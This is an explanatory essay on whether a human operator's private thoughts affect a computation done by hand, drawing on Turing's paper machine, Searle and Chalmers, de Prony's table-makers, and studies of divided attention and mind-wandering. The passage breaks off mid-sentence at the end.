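# Whether the private thoughts of a person carrying out a computation make any difference to it

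## What it takes for a person to carry out a computation

A person can run a computer program without a computer. The program is written out as a list of simple instructions, and the person follows them with pencil and paper, reading a mark, finding the rule that covers it, and writing the next mark. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, called a person working this way a paper machine, and in 1948 he described a chess-playing program he had written for one. The operator, the person carrying out the steps, did not need to know how to play chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, the operator did not even need to know that the marks were chess moves.

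Operators have thoughts and feelings of their own while they work, such as boredom or plans for lunch. Many philosophers hold that these make no difference to the computation. In *The Conscious Mind*, David Chalmers imagines a worker who updates slips of paper that stand in for neurons, and he calls the worker's consciousness "entirely irrelevant to the functioning of the system". He adds that a simple look-up table could do the worker's job.

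The claim that an operator's private thoughts make no difference to a computation is disputed mainly because it seems to cover the operator's ignorance as well as boredom or thoughts of lunch. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for handling symbols he could not read, and he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Those who accept the claim can reply that the operator's failure to understand is a fact about the operator and doesn't show whether the running program has a mind.

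Searle's Chinese room argument requires the answers to come out right even though he understands no Chinese. He and Chalmers therefore agree that the operator's understanding of Chinese makes no difference to the computation. They disagree about what the operator's case shows. Searle treats himself as representative of anything that runs the program, so if running it doesn't give him understanding, it won't give anything else understanding either. Chalmers treats the operator as one part of the machinery, which need not have the experiences of the whole system. Showing that the operator's thoughts don't affect the computation doesn't settle which of them is right.

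Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and guard the injured spot, so a being made of quite different materials could also be in pain. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include a desire for chocolate and thoughts about Manhattan and Harry Potter. Searle denies that running a program could ever be enough for intentionality, while a computational functionalist thinks the right program would be enough, whoever or whatever ran it.

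This topic involves three questions. Do an operator's stray thoughts alter the steps? Must somebody intend or understand the steps for there to be a computation at all? Is carrying out the right computation enough for a mind to exist? People often answer the first question and think they have answered the other two. The first has a short answer, which a very small computation is enough to show.

### A computation with two states

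A deterministic procedure is a set of rules under which the current state and the current input determine every next step. The state is what the person following the procedure has to keep track of between steps. For someone adding two long numbers by hand, it includes the carry. A run is the sequence of states and marks that someone produces on one occasion.

Requiring that a computation leave nothing to choice rules out some machines. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, distinguished automatic machines from choice machines. In an automatic machine, the state and the symbol under inspection completely determine each move. A choice machine sometimes halts until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. The operator's private thoughts matter to a choice machine, since hunger, for example, might affect the choice. The claim that such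 thoughts make no difference to a computation is therefore only plausible for automatic machines.

A parity checker is about as simple as an automatic machine can be while still doing something useful. It is a procedure for finding out whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s, and engineers use such checks to catch errors in transmitted data. There are two states, even and odd, and the operator starts in even. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it as it was. After each digit the operator writes down the new state, E or O. Four lines cover everything that can happen:

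| State now | Digit read | New state | Letter written |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | E |
| even | 1 | odd | O |
| odd | 0 | odd | O |
| odd | 1 | even | E |

Suppose two operators each get the row 1101. Vera is bored and hungry. Karl has quarrelled with his brother and mistakenly thinks the digits are a knitting pattern.

| Digit | Change of state | Letter | Vera's thoughts | Karl's thoughts |
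|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even to odd | O | is there soup today? | what he ought to have said |
| 1 | odd to even | E | there was soup yesterday | his brother started it |
| 0 | even to even | E | nothing much | this will be an ugly scarf |
| 1 | even to odd | O | a sandwich, then | whether to telephone |

Both sheets read O, E, E, O. Both operators finish in the odd state, which is correct because 1101 contains three 1s. The sheets would have been the same if Vera and Karl had swapped thoughts.

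A third person might count the 1s, get three, and write O. She would reach the same answer by a different procedure, with a running total as her state, so her run would differ from the one in the table. Two people can therefore reach the same answer without having the same run, and the claim about idle thoughts concerns the run.

### Why the rest of the operator's head drops out

Write *s* for the current state and *x* for the digit. The four-line table is then a function *f*, which takes *s* and *x* and gives back the new state and the letter to write:

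(new state, letter) = *f*(*s*, *x*)

Vera and Karl begin in the same state and read the same first digit, so *f* puts them in the same second state. They then read the same second digit, and the same reasoning applies at each step to the end of the row, however long it is. Thoughts about soup are not an input to *f*. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, illustrated the general point with a wheel that clicks round through three positions, a lever that can stop it, and a lamp that lights in one position. The last state and the input signal determine the next state, and a small table describes the whole device.

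A person's behaviour can depend on more things than a wheel's can. What Vera writes next could depend on the state *s*, the digit *x* and everything else going on in her, *t*, so her behaviour is some function *B*(*s*, *x*, *t*). To say that she follows the rules correctly is to say that *B*(*s*, *x*, *t*) equals *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *t* that comes up during the run. Describing her this way therefore already rules out *t* making any difference to her behaviour during the run.

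So the argument is sound, but it holds by definition. Accounts of mechanical methods include the same proviso. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* gives the philosopher Jack Copeland's conditions, which require that the method give the desired result if the person makes no errors, and that it demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* likewise describes a human being who works through a program's instructions without using any of the three.

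A daydream can cause a slip. Suppose Vera, thinking of soup, takes the second 1 for a 0. Her states then run odd, odd, odd, even, and her answer is wrong. If she also takes the next digit, the 0, for a 1, her states run odd, odd, even, odd, and the two errors cancel to give the right answer. Neither case refutes the argument, because she has not followed the rules in either. Philosophers disagree about what she has done instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that a mechanistic account treats a computing system as an organised mechanism with a function to perform, and counts a malfunction as a miscomputation. On a causal account, the faulty process counts as computing some other function.

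The brain events that go along with a person's thoughts may still affect how she carries out a computation. Vera's boredom, for example, may well show in her handwriting. Turing's description of discrete-state machines suggests why this usually does no harm. These machines jump between states so distinct that the chance of confusing them can be ignored. He contrasted them with the universe as a whole, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small differences do not grow like that in a discrete-state machine. A badly written O is still an O, and the next step depends on which letter it is, not on how it slants. But Turing also conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. The rest of Vera's mind leaves her steps unaffected only as long as her marks stay legible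 and she keeps paying attention.

### Matching the rules and implementing them

So far, Vera and Karl have only had to write the right letters. Whether that counts as carrying out the computation depends on what philosophers call implementation. A physical system implements an abstract computation when its causes and effects match the computation's rules or, as Chalmers puts it informally, when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

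Some accounts of computation bring in causes because a mere match between physical and computational states is too easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, which warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If the first and third temperatures are labeled 0 and the others 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just like a device that flips its state at every step. On the simple mapping account, which requires only a matching sequence, the rock has performed that device's computation. Stricter accounts rule this out because being at T doesn't cause the rock to reach T+1. At another time of day, it might be at T and grow cooler.

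An operator can be like the rock. A man who doodles O, E, E, O on every sheet because he likes the look of it will produce the same sheet as Vera on 1101. On 1001 he would write the same letters again, though the rules give O, O, O, E. His letters do not depend on the digits, so on any of the stricter accounts he is not checking parity, even when every letter is right. He differs from Vera in what made him write those letters and in what he would have written if the digits had been different, and for a human operator these are partly facts about the mind.

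### Five things in the operator's mind

"The operator's thoughts" is therefore too coarse a phrase. It covers at least five things, and the function argument does not treat them alike.

Idle thoughts, such as Vera's about soup, are those the operator has during the work that play no part in any step. The argument shows that they make no difference to the computation, but it gives no way of telling which thoughts are idle. A condition that Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024 provides a rough test. On their account, all the physical states that count as one computational state must be equally informative about the course of the computation. Vera in odd while thinking about soup and Vera in odd with nothing on her mind can count as the same state if the soup is no help in predicting her next letter. If thinking about soup makes her careless, it does help predict the letter,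 so the thought isn't idle. Karl would be a harder case if he silently counted the digits as he went. His count would show which occurrence of odd he had reached, and the rock fails the test because its temperature shows the same kind of thing. The natural solution is to let the letter on the paper alone represent the state and to exclude everything else about Karl.

Task thoughts are the perceptions and decisions by which the operator reads a mark, finds the rule and writes the result. Without them the run stops, unless something else does their job. Searle's operator has many of them, since he recognises the Chinese symbols by their shapes and understands the English rules as well as any native speaker. Memory can also be part of the task. If Vera keeps "odd" in her head and never looks back at her last letter, that memory carries the state. Turing allowed for this when he compared a machine's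 store partly to a human calculator's paper and partly to the calculator's memory. Whether a thought is idle or part of the task depends on what it does, not what it is about, so a tune that Vera hums is idle until she uses it to keep her place in the row.

Vera also intends to go on following the rules. This intention is not in any of the table's four lines, but if she lost it after the second digit, she would not write a third letter. An electronic parity checker does the same job without intentions, which suggests that the steps must continue and that an intention is only the usual way a person keeps carrying them out.

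A disposition is what the operator would do in a given circumstance, whether or not that circumstance arises. Suppose that Karl has resolved to write nothing but E after any run of three 0s. The row 1101 contains no such run, so his sheet is the same as before. *B* agrees with *f* in every situation he actually met but differs from it in one he did not meet. On the simple mapping account, this difference doesn't matter. It is harder to dismiss on accounts that depend on which transitions would have followed from which states, so an unspoken resolve that never shows on the paper might bear on whether Karl was implementing the parity checker.

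The last possible requirement is that the marks mean something to the operator. Karl's belief about knitting does not change his letters, but some philosophers think that computation itself depends on meaning. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends the view that semantic properties distinguish things that compute, such as laptops and nervous systems, from things that don't, such as stomachs and hurricanes. Critics of such views object that the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to presuppose representation. Even if Shagrir is right, the marks may not have to mean anything to the operator, since their meaning might come from whoever set the task. Searle has argued, more radically, that a system implements a program only relative to an observer who interprets it that way, so that even his wall could count as running a word processor. On that view, every computation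 depends on somebody's mind, though not necessarily the operator's. Chalmers grants that one system usually implements several computations and that an observer's purposes decide which of them gets attention, but he maintains that it is a matter of fact which ones the system implements.

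## Turing's human computer and the note of instructions

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who calculated for a living. In his 1936 paper, Turing analysed what such a person does. He needed the analysis to settle a question in logic, the Entscheidungsproblem or decision problem, which is whether a mechanical method exists for finding out if any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. To prove that there isn't one, he had to say precisely what a mechanical method could be, and he did this by considering what a clerk can do with pencil and paper. He gave two versions of the analysis, and only the first refers to the clerk's states of mind.

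### A clerk with squared paper

Turing starts with paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. The two-dimensional layout is only a convenience, so he replaces the page with a long tape. The clerk writes symbols from a finite stock and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing illustrates this limit with the numbering of theorems. A reader can recognise a theorem at a glance if its number is below 1,000 or so. If a very long paper mentions Theorem 157767733443477 twice, the reader has to compare the two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Turing treats that comparison as many steps, because each step has to be simple enough for the clerk to do at a glance.

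The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on his "state of mind". In one step he can change a single symbol or move his attention to squares a short distance away, and his state of mind may change. Turing supposes that only finitely many states of mind "need be taken into account", because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. A machine with one internal condition for each state of mind can then do the clerk's work.

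Turing's phrase "need be taken into account" allows for a clerk with countless moods and passing thoughts. In effect, he counts two conditions of the clerk as different states of mind only if the difference can affect the work. Vera, who was checking whether a row of digits had an even or odd number of 1s, has just two states of mind in this sense, however much she thinks about soup. The first version therefore leaves out idle thoughts from the start, so it provides no separate evidence that they are harmless.

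### Leaving a note

In the second version, Turing replaces the state of mind with something "more physical and definite". A clerk can always break off, forget all about the work and come back to it later, but he must then leave a note of instructions explaining how to continue. Turing supposes that the clerk never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. Turing calls the symbols on the tape, followed by the current note, the "state formula", and each state formula determines the next.

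A note can replace a state of mind because a state of mind, in Turing's sense, determines only what the clerk does on seeing each symbol and which state comes next. There are finitely many states and symbols, so all of this fits into a table.

Vera's note needs slightly more than the rules for her present state. If she left only the two lines for "even" and then read a 1, she would have to write a note for "odd" without knowing its rules. The simplest remedy is to copy the whole four-line table into every note and add the current state and the position of the next digit. On the row 1101 her work would go as follows:

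| Sitting | State in the note she finds | Digit read | Letter written | State in the note she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | 1 | O | odd |
| 2 | odd | 1 | E | even |
| 3 | even | 0 | E | even |
| 4 | even | 1 | O | odd |

The letters are O, E, E, O, the same as when she did the job in one go. Between sittings she can forget the digits, the purpose of the exercise and even that she had started it. Karl could do the third sitting if he found the note.

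The earlier argument from the function *f* relied on the assumption that Vera follows the rules. The note is a practical way to keep her other thoughts from carrying over from one step to the next, because anything in her head that she hasn't written down is gone by the next sitting. A deterministic procedure therefore doesn't require the operator to have a continuous train of thought, or to remember anything about earlier steps beyond what she has written down.

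The note replaces Vera's memory of the work but not her thoughts about the task. Turing wants the note in a standard form, and she still has to remember how to read it, since a second note explaining how to read the first would need reading too. Turing calls the note the "counterpart" of the state of mind, but he doesn't conclude that the clerk has no mind or doesn't use it. Wittgenstein later remarked that Turing's machines are humans who calculate.

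A daydream can still cause a lasting error if it makes Vera write the wrong state in her note. She starts the next sitting from that state, even though she has forgotten the daydream.

### Where a choice comes in

All this holds only for automatic machines. A choice machine sometimes has to wait for an external operator to make a choice, and Turing mentions work with axiomatic systems as a possible use. At a given point in a proof search, several rules of inference may apply, and the system does not specify which to use.

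The parity checker's function needed only the state *s* and the symbol *x*. A choice machine needs a third input at some steps, the choice *c*:

(new state, letter) = *f*(*s*, *x*, *c*)

A person who works through such a procedure by hand carries out the steps and also acts as the outsider who chooses. Her private thoughts can affect *c*, but nothing else as long as she obeys the rules. Once she has chosen, the next step follows as strictly as it would in an automatic machine. Two operators who start the same way and make the same choices will produce the same run, even if they chose for different reasons.

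She could also leave the choice to a die. In his 1950 paper, Turing described digital computers with a random element, which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the number. An operator who obeys that instruction reads *c* off the die just as she reads a digit off the paper, so her mood again makes no difference. If she instead picks a number on a whim, her mood may determine the number and so change the run.

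Her sheet need not show which method she used. Turing pointed out that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of pi will look much the same. An operator who uses the digits of pi in order is again following an automatic procedure, however erratic her choices look. Over many choices, an operator acting on a whim may pick seven too often or avoid repeating herself, which a fair die would not do. That would spoil a procedure that relied on even odds, such as drawing a random sample.

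In some cases the chooser can be dispensed with. In a footnote to the 1936 paper, Turing supposes that every choice in a search for proofs is between 0 and 1. He then turns each sequence of choices *i*₁, *i*₂, …, *i*ₙ into a single number:

2ⁿ + *i*₁2ⁿ⁻¹ + *i*₂2ⁿ⁻² + … + *i*ₙ

The choices 0, 1, 1 give 8 + 0 + 2 + 1, or 11. The first term ensures that sequences of different lengths get different numbers, so a single 0 gives 2 and two 0s give 4. An automatic machine can carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, eventually reaching every proof that any chooser could have found. The chooser's whims affect which proofs she finds and how soon, but not which formulas are provable.

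### De Prony's table-makers

The human computer of Turing's 1950 paper follows fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Employers had organised people to work in roughly this way long before Turing. The best-known case dates from the 1790s, when the French government put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing new mathematical tables to go with the metric system. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes how he modelled the work on the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, where each worker performs one small part of the job.

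De Prony divided his staff into three groups. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he writes that the first consisted of four or five geometers "of very high merit", who dealt with the formulas. The second group, seven or eight experienced calculators, turned the formulas into starting numbers. The third and largest group filled in the rest of the tables using only addition and subtraction.

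They could do this because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences go up by 2 each time. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 7 and gets 9, then adds 9 to 16 and gets 25. She can continue the column for pages without knowing that the numbers are squares. De Prony's tables required more columns of differences, as many as seven for some of the logarithms, but the work was the same kind.

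Charles Babbage, the British mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described the project in 1832. He reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that these people usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. De Prony, whom Daston quotes, wrote about their intelligence rather than their schooling, saying that the sheets with the fewest errors came from people of "the most limited intelligence", who had "an automatic existence, so to speak". Babbage took the project as evidence that a machine could do the third group's work.

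Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, compared de Prony's statements with staff lists and the manuscripts. In 1801 de Prony put the number of computers at sixty or eighty, and in 1832 he put it at 150 to 200. Roegel thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. He also doubts the popular story that they were hairdressers who had lost their work because of the Revolution, though he thinks it may have been true of two or three. His lower figure also weakens Babbage's remark, because if nine-tenths of 25 people knew only addition and subtraction, they outperformed only two or three better-educated workers.

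The instructions also seem to have been less complete than the pin-factory comparison suggests. Roegel writes that much about the work seems to have been "left unspecified", though adding and subtracting may look simple. The written introduction to the tables mentions a single directly calculated starting value for one set of logarithms, but the manuscripts show three. Where the instructions didn't cover a step, somebody had to decide how to go on, and at those points the project resembled a choice machine more than an automatic machine.

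Daston disputes that this kind of work was mindless. Calculating by hand was monotonous, but it demanded constant attention. Practice made people faster, but they risked more errors if they let the work become almost unconscious, as a factory worker's movements might. In 1837 British computers rebelled against an extra hour a day for calculations on Halley's Comet, protesting that their ordinary hours were already enough of a mental strain. Calculating machines did not end the strain. Psychologists who studied French railway clerks using them in 1931 found that the clerks' hand movements could become automatic but that their attention could not lapse. Later experimenters measured the effect of distraction on calculation more directly.

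De Prony's remark and Daston's account are compatible if "an automatic existence" meant having few ideas about the work rather than paying little attention to it. A worker who knows nothing about logarithms has no basis for guessing the next figure or for skipping a step that looks unnecessary. This is a conjecture that de Prony's remark is too slight to establish. Turing's chess game is better evidence that knowing the subject can interfere with following the rules, because it was recorded move by move.

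### Turing plays a program by hand

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any program. He called this a paper machine and thought it could play chess tolerably well. He advised that its operator be both a mathematician and a chess player so that the work would go fairly fast, whereas de Prony had found his best operators among people who knew little.

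Turing wrote the chess program that year with his friend David Champernowne. Friedel and Kasparov (2017) set out its rules in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. Positions also earn points for features such as how freely the pieces can move, how safe the king is and how far the pawns have advanced. The operator must look a few moves ahead and follow every exchange of captures until no more are possible. In Manchester in 1952, Turing played the program by hand against a colleague, Alick Glennie, taking at least 15 minutes over each move. The program lost in 29 moves.

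In 2004 Mathias Feist, a programmer at the chess software company ChessBase, turned the rules into a working program, but it did not reproduce the game. Friedel and Kasparov count ten departures, although their annotated score marks eleven and they discuss another, at move four, that the score leaves out. After weeks of looking for a mistake, the company consulted Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, who wrote his own program from Turing's description. It departed from the game in most of the same places, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

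Turing's play first departs from the reconstructed program's on the first move. He advanced the pawn in front of his king by two squares, and the program advances it by one. The two moves differ on only two of the program's scores. A pawn earns 0.2 points for each square it advances. For the king's safety, the operator imagines a queen on the king's square, counts the squares it could move to and deducts the square root of that number.

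| Advance | Points for the pawn | Deduction for the king | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| two squares | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| one square | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The shorter advance is therefore better by 0.2. Turing correctly gave his own move 4.2 points, but he also added an asterisk to show that every other move scored lower, which is wrong. Feist thinks he never worked out the score of the shorter advance. As a chess player, Turing knew that the king's safety hardly matters at the start of a game. He probably saw that the pawn would score 0.2 less, assumed that everything else was equal and rejected the shorter advance.

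If Feist is right, Turing's chess knowledge influenced the result even though the rules left him no choices. He skipped a calculation that seemed pointless to him but would have changed the move. Friedel and Kasparov compare this habit to alpha-beta pruning, a technique that later programs used to avoid examining every possibility. The comparison is generous, because alpha-beta pruning skips a line of play only when earlier results prove that it cannot affect the decision, whereas Turing was guessing.

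Other departures look like ordinary mistakes. At move five he gave a bishop move 3.5 points, although the rules required him to follow captures to the end and a series of captures after this move costs White a pawn. Good chess judgement would have warned him against it. Fatigue may also have played a part, since two of the eleven departures in the annotated score come in the first fourteen moves and nine in the last fifteen. Champernowne, who assisted at the game, suspected that they had been "a bit slapdash" because the arithmetic was so tedious. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told Friedel to look for the bug in Turing, who "did not care about details".

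More than a third of the machine's moves were not the ones its rules required, so on a strict view Turing and Glennie's game was not a run of the program, although Kasparov has called it the first game a machine ever played. The departures support the suspicion that a skilled operator's judgement can influence the work, though only the first move shows clearly how.

Turing's opinions did not always affect the moves he recorded for the machine. In a typed draft of his account, which gives different moves from the twenty-first onwards, he wrote down one of the machine's captures even though he described it as a "most inappropriate move from a positional point of view".

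## Abacus users and others who think about something else

Turing had his mind on chess while he worked through his program, and his knowledge of the game seems to have led him into error. Vera's thoughts about soup are unrelated to her row of digits, and they make no difference as long as she follows the rules. How long a real person can follow rules while thinking about something else is a separate question. Psychologists have studied it by giving people two tasks at once, and abacus experts have done remarkably well.

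### Adding on an imagined abacus

An abacus is a frame of beads in columns, one column for each digit of a number. *A Feel for Numbers* (Cho and So, 2018) describes a kind with a horizontal bar that separates one upper bead from four lower ones in each column. The upper bead counts as five when the user pushes it down to the bar, and each lower bead counts as one when she pushes it up. A column showing 7 has only two lower beads left to push up, so to add 4 she takes away 6, which leaves 1, and adds 1 to the next column on the left. The beads then show 11. Rules like this cover every case, so adding on an abacus is a deterministic procedure, and the beads hold its state.

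After long practice, abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus, often still moving their fingers. In 1977 Hatano, Miyake and Binks tested ten skilled users doing this. Li, Chen and Huang report in *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* (2016) that the users had to add ten numbers of three to five figures each while the experimenters distracted them. They could answer simple non-mathematical questions without slowing down or making more errors, but mathematical questions were very difficult for them. According to Cho and So, most also did worse when they had to keep their hands still or tap their fingers, although the two most advanced still got nearly all the sums right.

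The first result is what Vera's case requires, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only ten people, and nobody knows how much thought they put into answering a simple question. They may also have switched quickly between the sum and the question, answering between two movements of the beads.

The possibility that people switch between tasks is a serious objection to the claim that they can think about two things at once, but it matters much less here. Turing's clerk could forget his work completely between sittings as long as he left a note. Similarly, an abacus user who answers a question partway through a sum can still get the sum right without attending to both at the same instant, as long as she keeps the imagined beads in place. A mathematical question probably puts them at risk because she needs the same imagined abacus to answer it.

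A later study by Hatano's group, described by Li and colleagues, supports this explanation. The group tested the memory of three national champions in mental calculation. Visual and spatial tasks disrupted the champions' memory for digits more than verbal tasks did, while verbal tasks were more disruptive to their memory for letters. The subject of an idle thought can therefore affect the risk of a mistake, because thoughts about some subjects compete for the part of the mind that holds the state of the calculation.

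In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Frank and Barner report that children in India who had learned the method seemed to store the imagined abacus as a series of separate columns. They also had practised users and untrained people calculate while dealing with words, which disturbed the practised users relatively little and the untrained people much more. Most people's mental arithmetic depends partly on inner speech. According to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024), it depends on inner speech more when they have to carry or borrow.

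The untrained group had not spent years practising another method, so comparing the groups is not enough to show whether the imagined abacus or practice alone protected the trained users. But interference with their hands disturbed the trained users more than words did, which practice alone would not explain. The findings for the most skilled users are inconsistent. Cho and So note that finger drumming did not affect Frank and Barner's most advanced participants, whereas a 2017 study found that advanced learners did far worse when they had to make other movements.

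Cho and So tested 176 children aged six to eight. Those at an intermediate level did worse at mental arithmetic when they couldn't move their hands, but advanced children scored just as well. The gestures seem to have carried out part of the calculation for the intermediate children. The advanced children no longer needed them, though their hand movements would have looked much the same to an onlooker.

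### Taking dictation while reading

In 1896 the future writer Gertrude Stein and Leon Solomons experimented on themselves at Harvard. One read a story silently while writing down words the other dictated. They reported that the writing eventually became unconscious. In 1915 two researchers in Wyoming tried something similar and said they had remained aware of what they were writing throughout. Hirst, Neisser and Spelke (1978), in *Divided Attention*, therefore measured performance and did not use introspection systematically.

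Two students, Diane and John, practised reading stories while taking dictation for an hour a day. At first they found it impossible to do both. After about six weeks they read at their normal speed and understood the stories as well as when they did nothing else. They wrote about 9.5 words a minute, with few omissions or misspellings. The dictation corresponds to an operator's steps and the story to her other thoughts, and following a story by Katherine Mansfield surely takes more attention than idle thoughts about lunch.

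The experimenters dictated 20 words in a row from a single category, such as animals, and later lists whose words formed sentences. Diane and John noticed nothing special about these, although both noticed a list of rhymes. They wrote the words correctly without taking in how they were related, much as Karl checks parity while believing he is copying a knitting pattern.

To find out whether people were switching between reading and taking dictation, Hirst and colleagues trained four others to do both at once. Someone reading an easy story might attend to the dictation while skipping words she can guess, so once the four had mastered stories, the experimenters gave them encyclopedia articles, which are harder to skim. Three did just as well with the articles, but the fourth slowed down considerably. The readers may still have switched too fast for anyone to detect. The experimenters dismissed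 that suggestion as untestable, and such switching by an operator would, again, be harmless.

Copying whole sentences was much harder. Of the five people who tried, two failed after 21 weeks of practice and a third gave up after 17. The other two, Mary and Arlene, learned to do it and understood what they wrote. In one kind of test, they might hear about a nearby volcano and then hear that it had begun to rumble. Afterwards they tended to recognise "The volcano began to rumble" as one of the sentences, although nobody had dictated it.

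Their understanding also affected what they wrote. Mary and Arlene made fewer errors with sentences than with strings of unrelated words, because the meaning of a sentence helps a listener identify a word she hasn't heard clearly. Understanding was therefore a task thought for them. The digits on Vera's sheet are easy to tell apart, so knowing what they were for wouldn't help her read them.

### Choosing two responses at once

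Many psychologists think that the mind has a bottleneck. *Is multitasking efficient?* (Jung, Janczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which divides a simple task into perceiving something, selecting a response and carrying it out. On this view, the first and last stages can overlap with another task, but people can select only one response at a time, so the second selection has to wait. Harold Pashler, the best-known defender of this view, wrote in 1992 of "surprisingly severe and stubborn limits" that thousands of practice trials do not generally remove. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* (2026) describes a rival account, in which both selections happen at the same time but more slowly, because they share a limited capacity.

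*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) challenged the claim that the bottleneck is permanent. Eight students learned to say "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and to press one of three keys depending on where a letter O appeared on a screen. Each task is a small table of rules, rather like Vera's but without a state to remember. After about 2,000 trials of each, the students answered a tone and an O together almost as fast as either alone. They were 11 milliseconds slower on the tones and 4 on the keys, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

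Delays returned when the experimenters told the same students to always answer the tones first. If the O appeared very soon after the tone, key presses became slower and errors on them rose to 12%. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people may hold back one response because of how they have decided to schedule the tasks, even when they can select both responses at once. In a harder version of the experiment, five of 11 new students became nearly perfect at doing the two tasks together after practice, two improved less, and four were still much slower when they did both.

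Even a strict bottleneck need not change an operator's steps. If Vera's choice between soup and a sandwich competes with her choice of a letter, the letter may come a fraction of a second late. She may still lose no time overall. Jung and colleagues give an example of two tasks that take 500 milliseconds each. If the second starts 50 milliseconds after the first and the bottleneck delays it by 200, both are finished after 750 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 if done one after the other. In their two experiments, with 18 and 32 people, overlapping the tasks saved time.

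All these people were trying to do both tasks well. A daydreamer isn't, and she may stop attending to her work without deciding to.

### When attention drifts

Researchers often study mind-wandering with a deliberately dull task. Digits appear one at a time, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Occasionally the experimenter asks what she was paying attention to just before the question. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave a ten-minute version to 310 students. From the first third of the task to the last, a combined measure of accuracy fell by about 7%, and the students' ratings of how far their minds had wandered rose by 26%. Students with larger increases in mind-wandering tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48).

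People's minds probably wander more the longer they work. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a review that located 68 research reports and reanalysed data on individual participants, found this trend. De Prony's workers worked for far longer than Schwartzman's students, so they had more time to get bored.

A correlation doesn't show that the wandering caused the errors. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) argues that people may report more wandering because they have done badly. The researchers made people commit errors to see whether this changed their reports. The problem mainly affects questionnaires filled in after the task, though someone who has just noticed a mistake might also answer differently when asked during it.

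*Mind-wandering in China and the UK* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that those whose stray thoughts were more often about the task made more errors, while those who thought more about unrelated things made fewer. The correlations were modest, 0.31 in each direction, and people who are struggling may think more about how they are doing. Turing at the chessboard would still fit this pattern better than Vera does.

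Mind-wandering may also interfere with an operator's ability to notice and correct her slips. Reber, Chaieb and colleagues (2026), in *Single‐Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring*, gave the digit task to epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. After missing a required key press, patients responded correctly to the next digit that required one 68% of the time when they were attending to the task, but only 45% of the time when their minds were wandering. After a correct response, the figures were almost equal, at 97% and 96%. As a group, brain cells that were more active after errors than after correct responses no longer showed this difference during mind-wandering.

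The behavioural result is fragile. It came from 23 patients and the 12 seconds before each question. When Reber and colleagues used longer or shorter periods, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. But if the result holds up, it affects how well an operator can check her own work.

### How slips add up

Even a careful operator will probably make mistakes in a long computation. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is

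(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A person who makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps will complete 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time. They will complete 10,000 steps without error about 0.005% of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts.

The final answer can be right despite errors, because two misreadings cancel each other out in the parity checker. With an average of ten errors in 10,000 digits, the number of errors is about as likely to be even as odd, so her last letter is right about half the time, which is no better than chance. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that somebody followed the rules throughout.

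Vera can remove most errors by doing each step twice and starting it again whenever the two results disagree. An error survives only if both attempts go wrong in the same way. If the attempts are independent, that happens at most once in a million steps, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is 1/1,000,000, so about 99% of 10,000-step runs are free of error. This doubles the work, and she also has to start about 20 steps again in each run.

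The attempts may not be independent, however. A badly printed digit could mislead her both times, and so could a daydream that lasts for several seconds. The patients' results give a rough idea of the damage. They got the next response wrong after an error 32% of the time when attentive and 55% of the time when their minds were wandering. If Vera repeated her own errors that often, most of the benefit would disappear:

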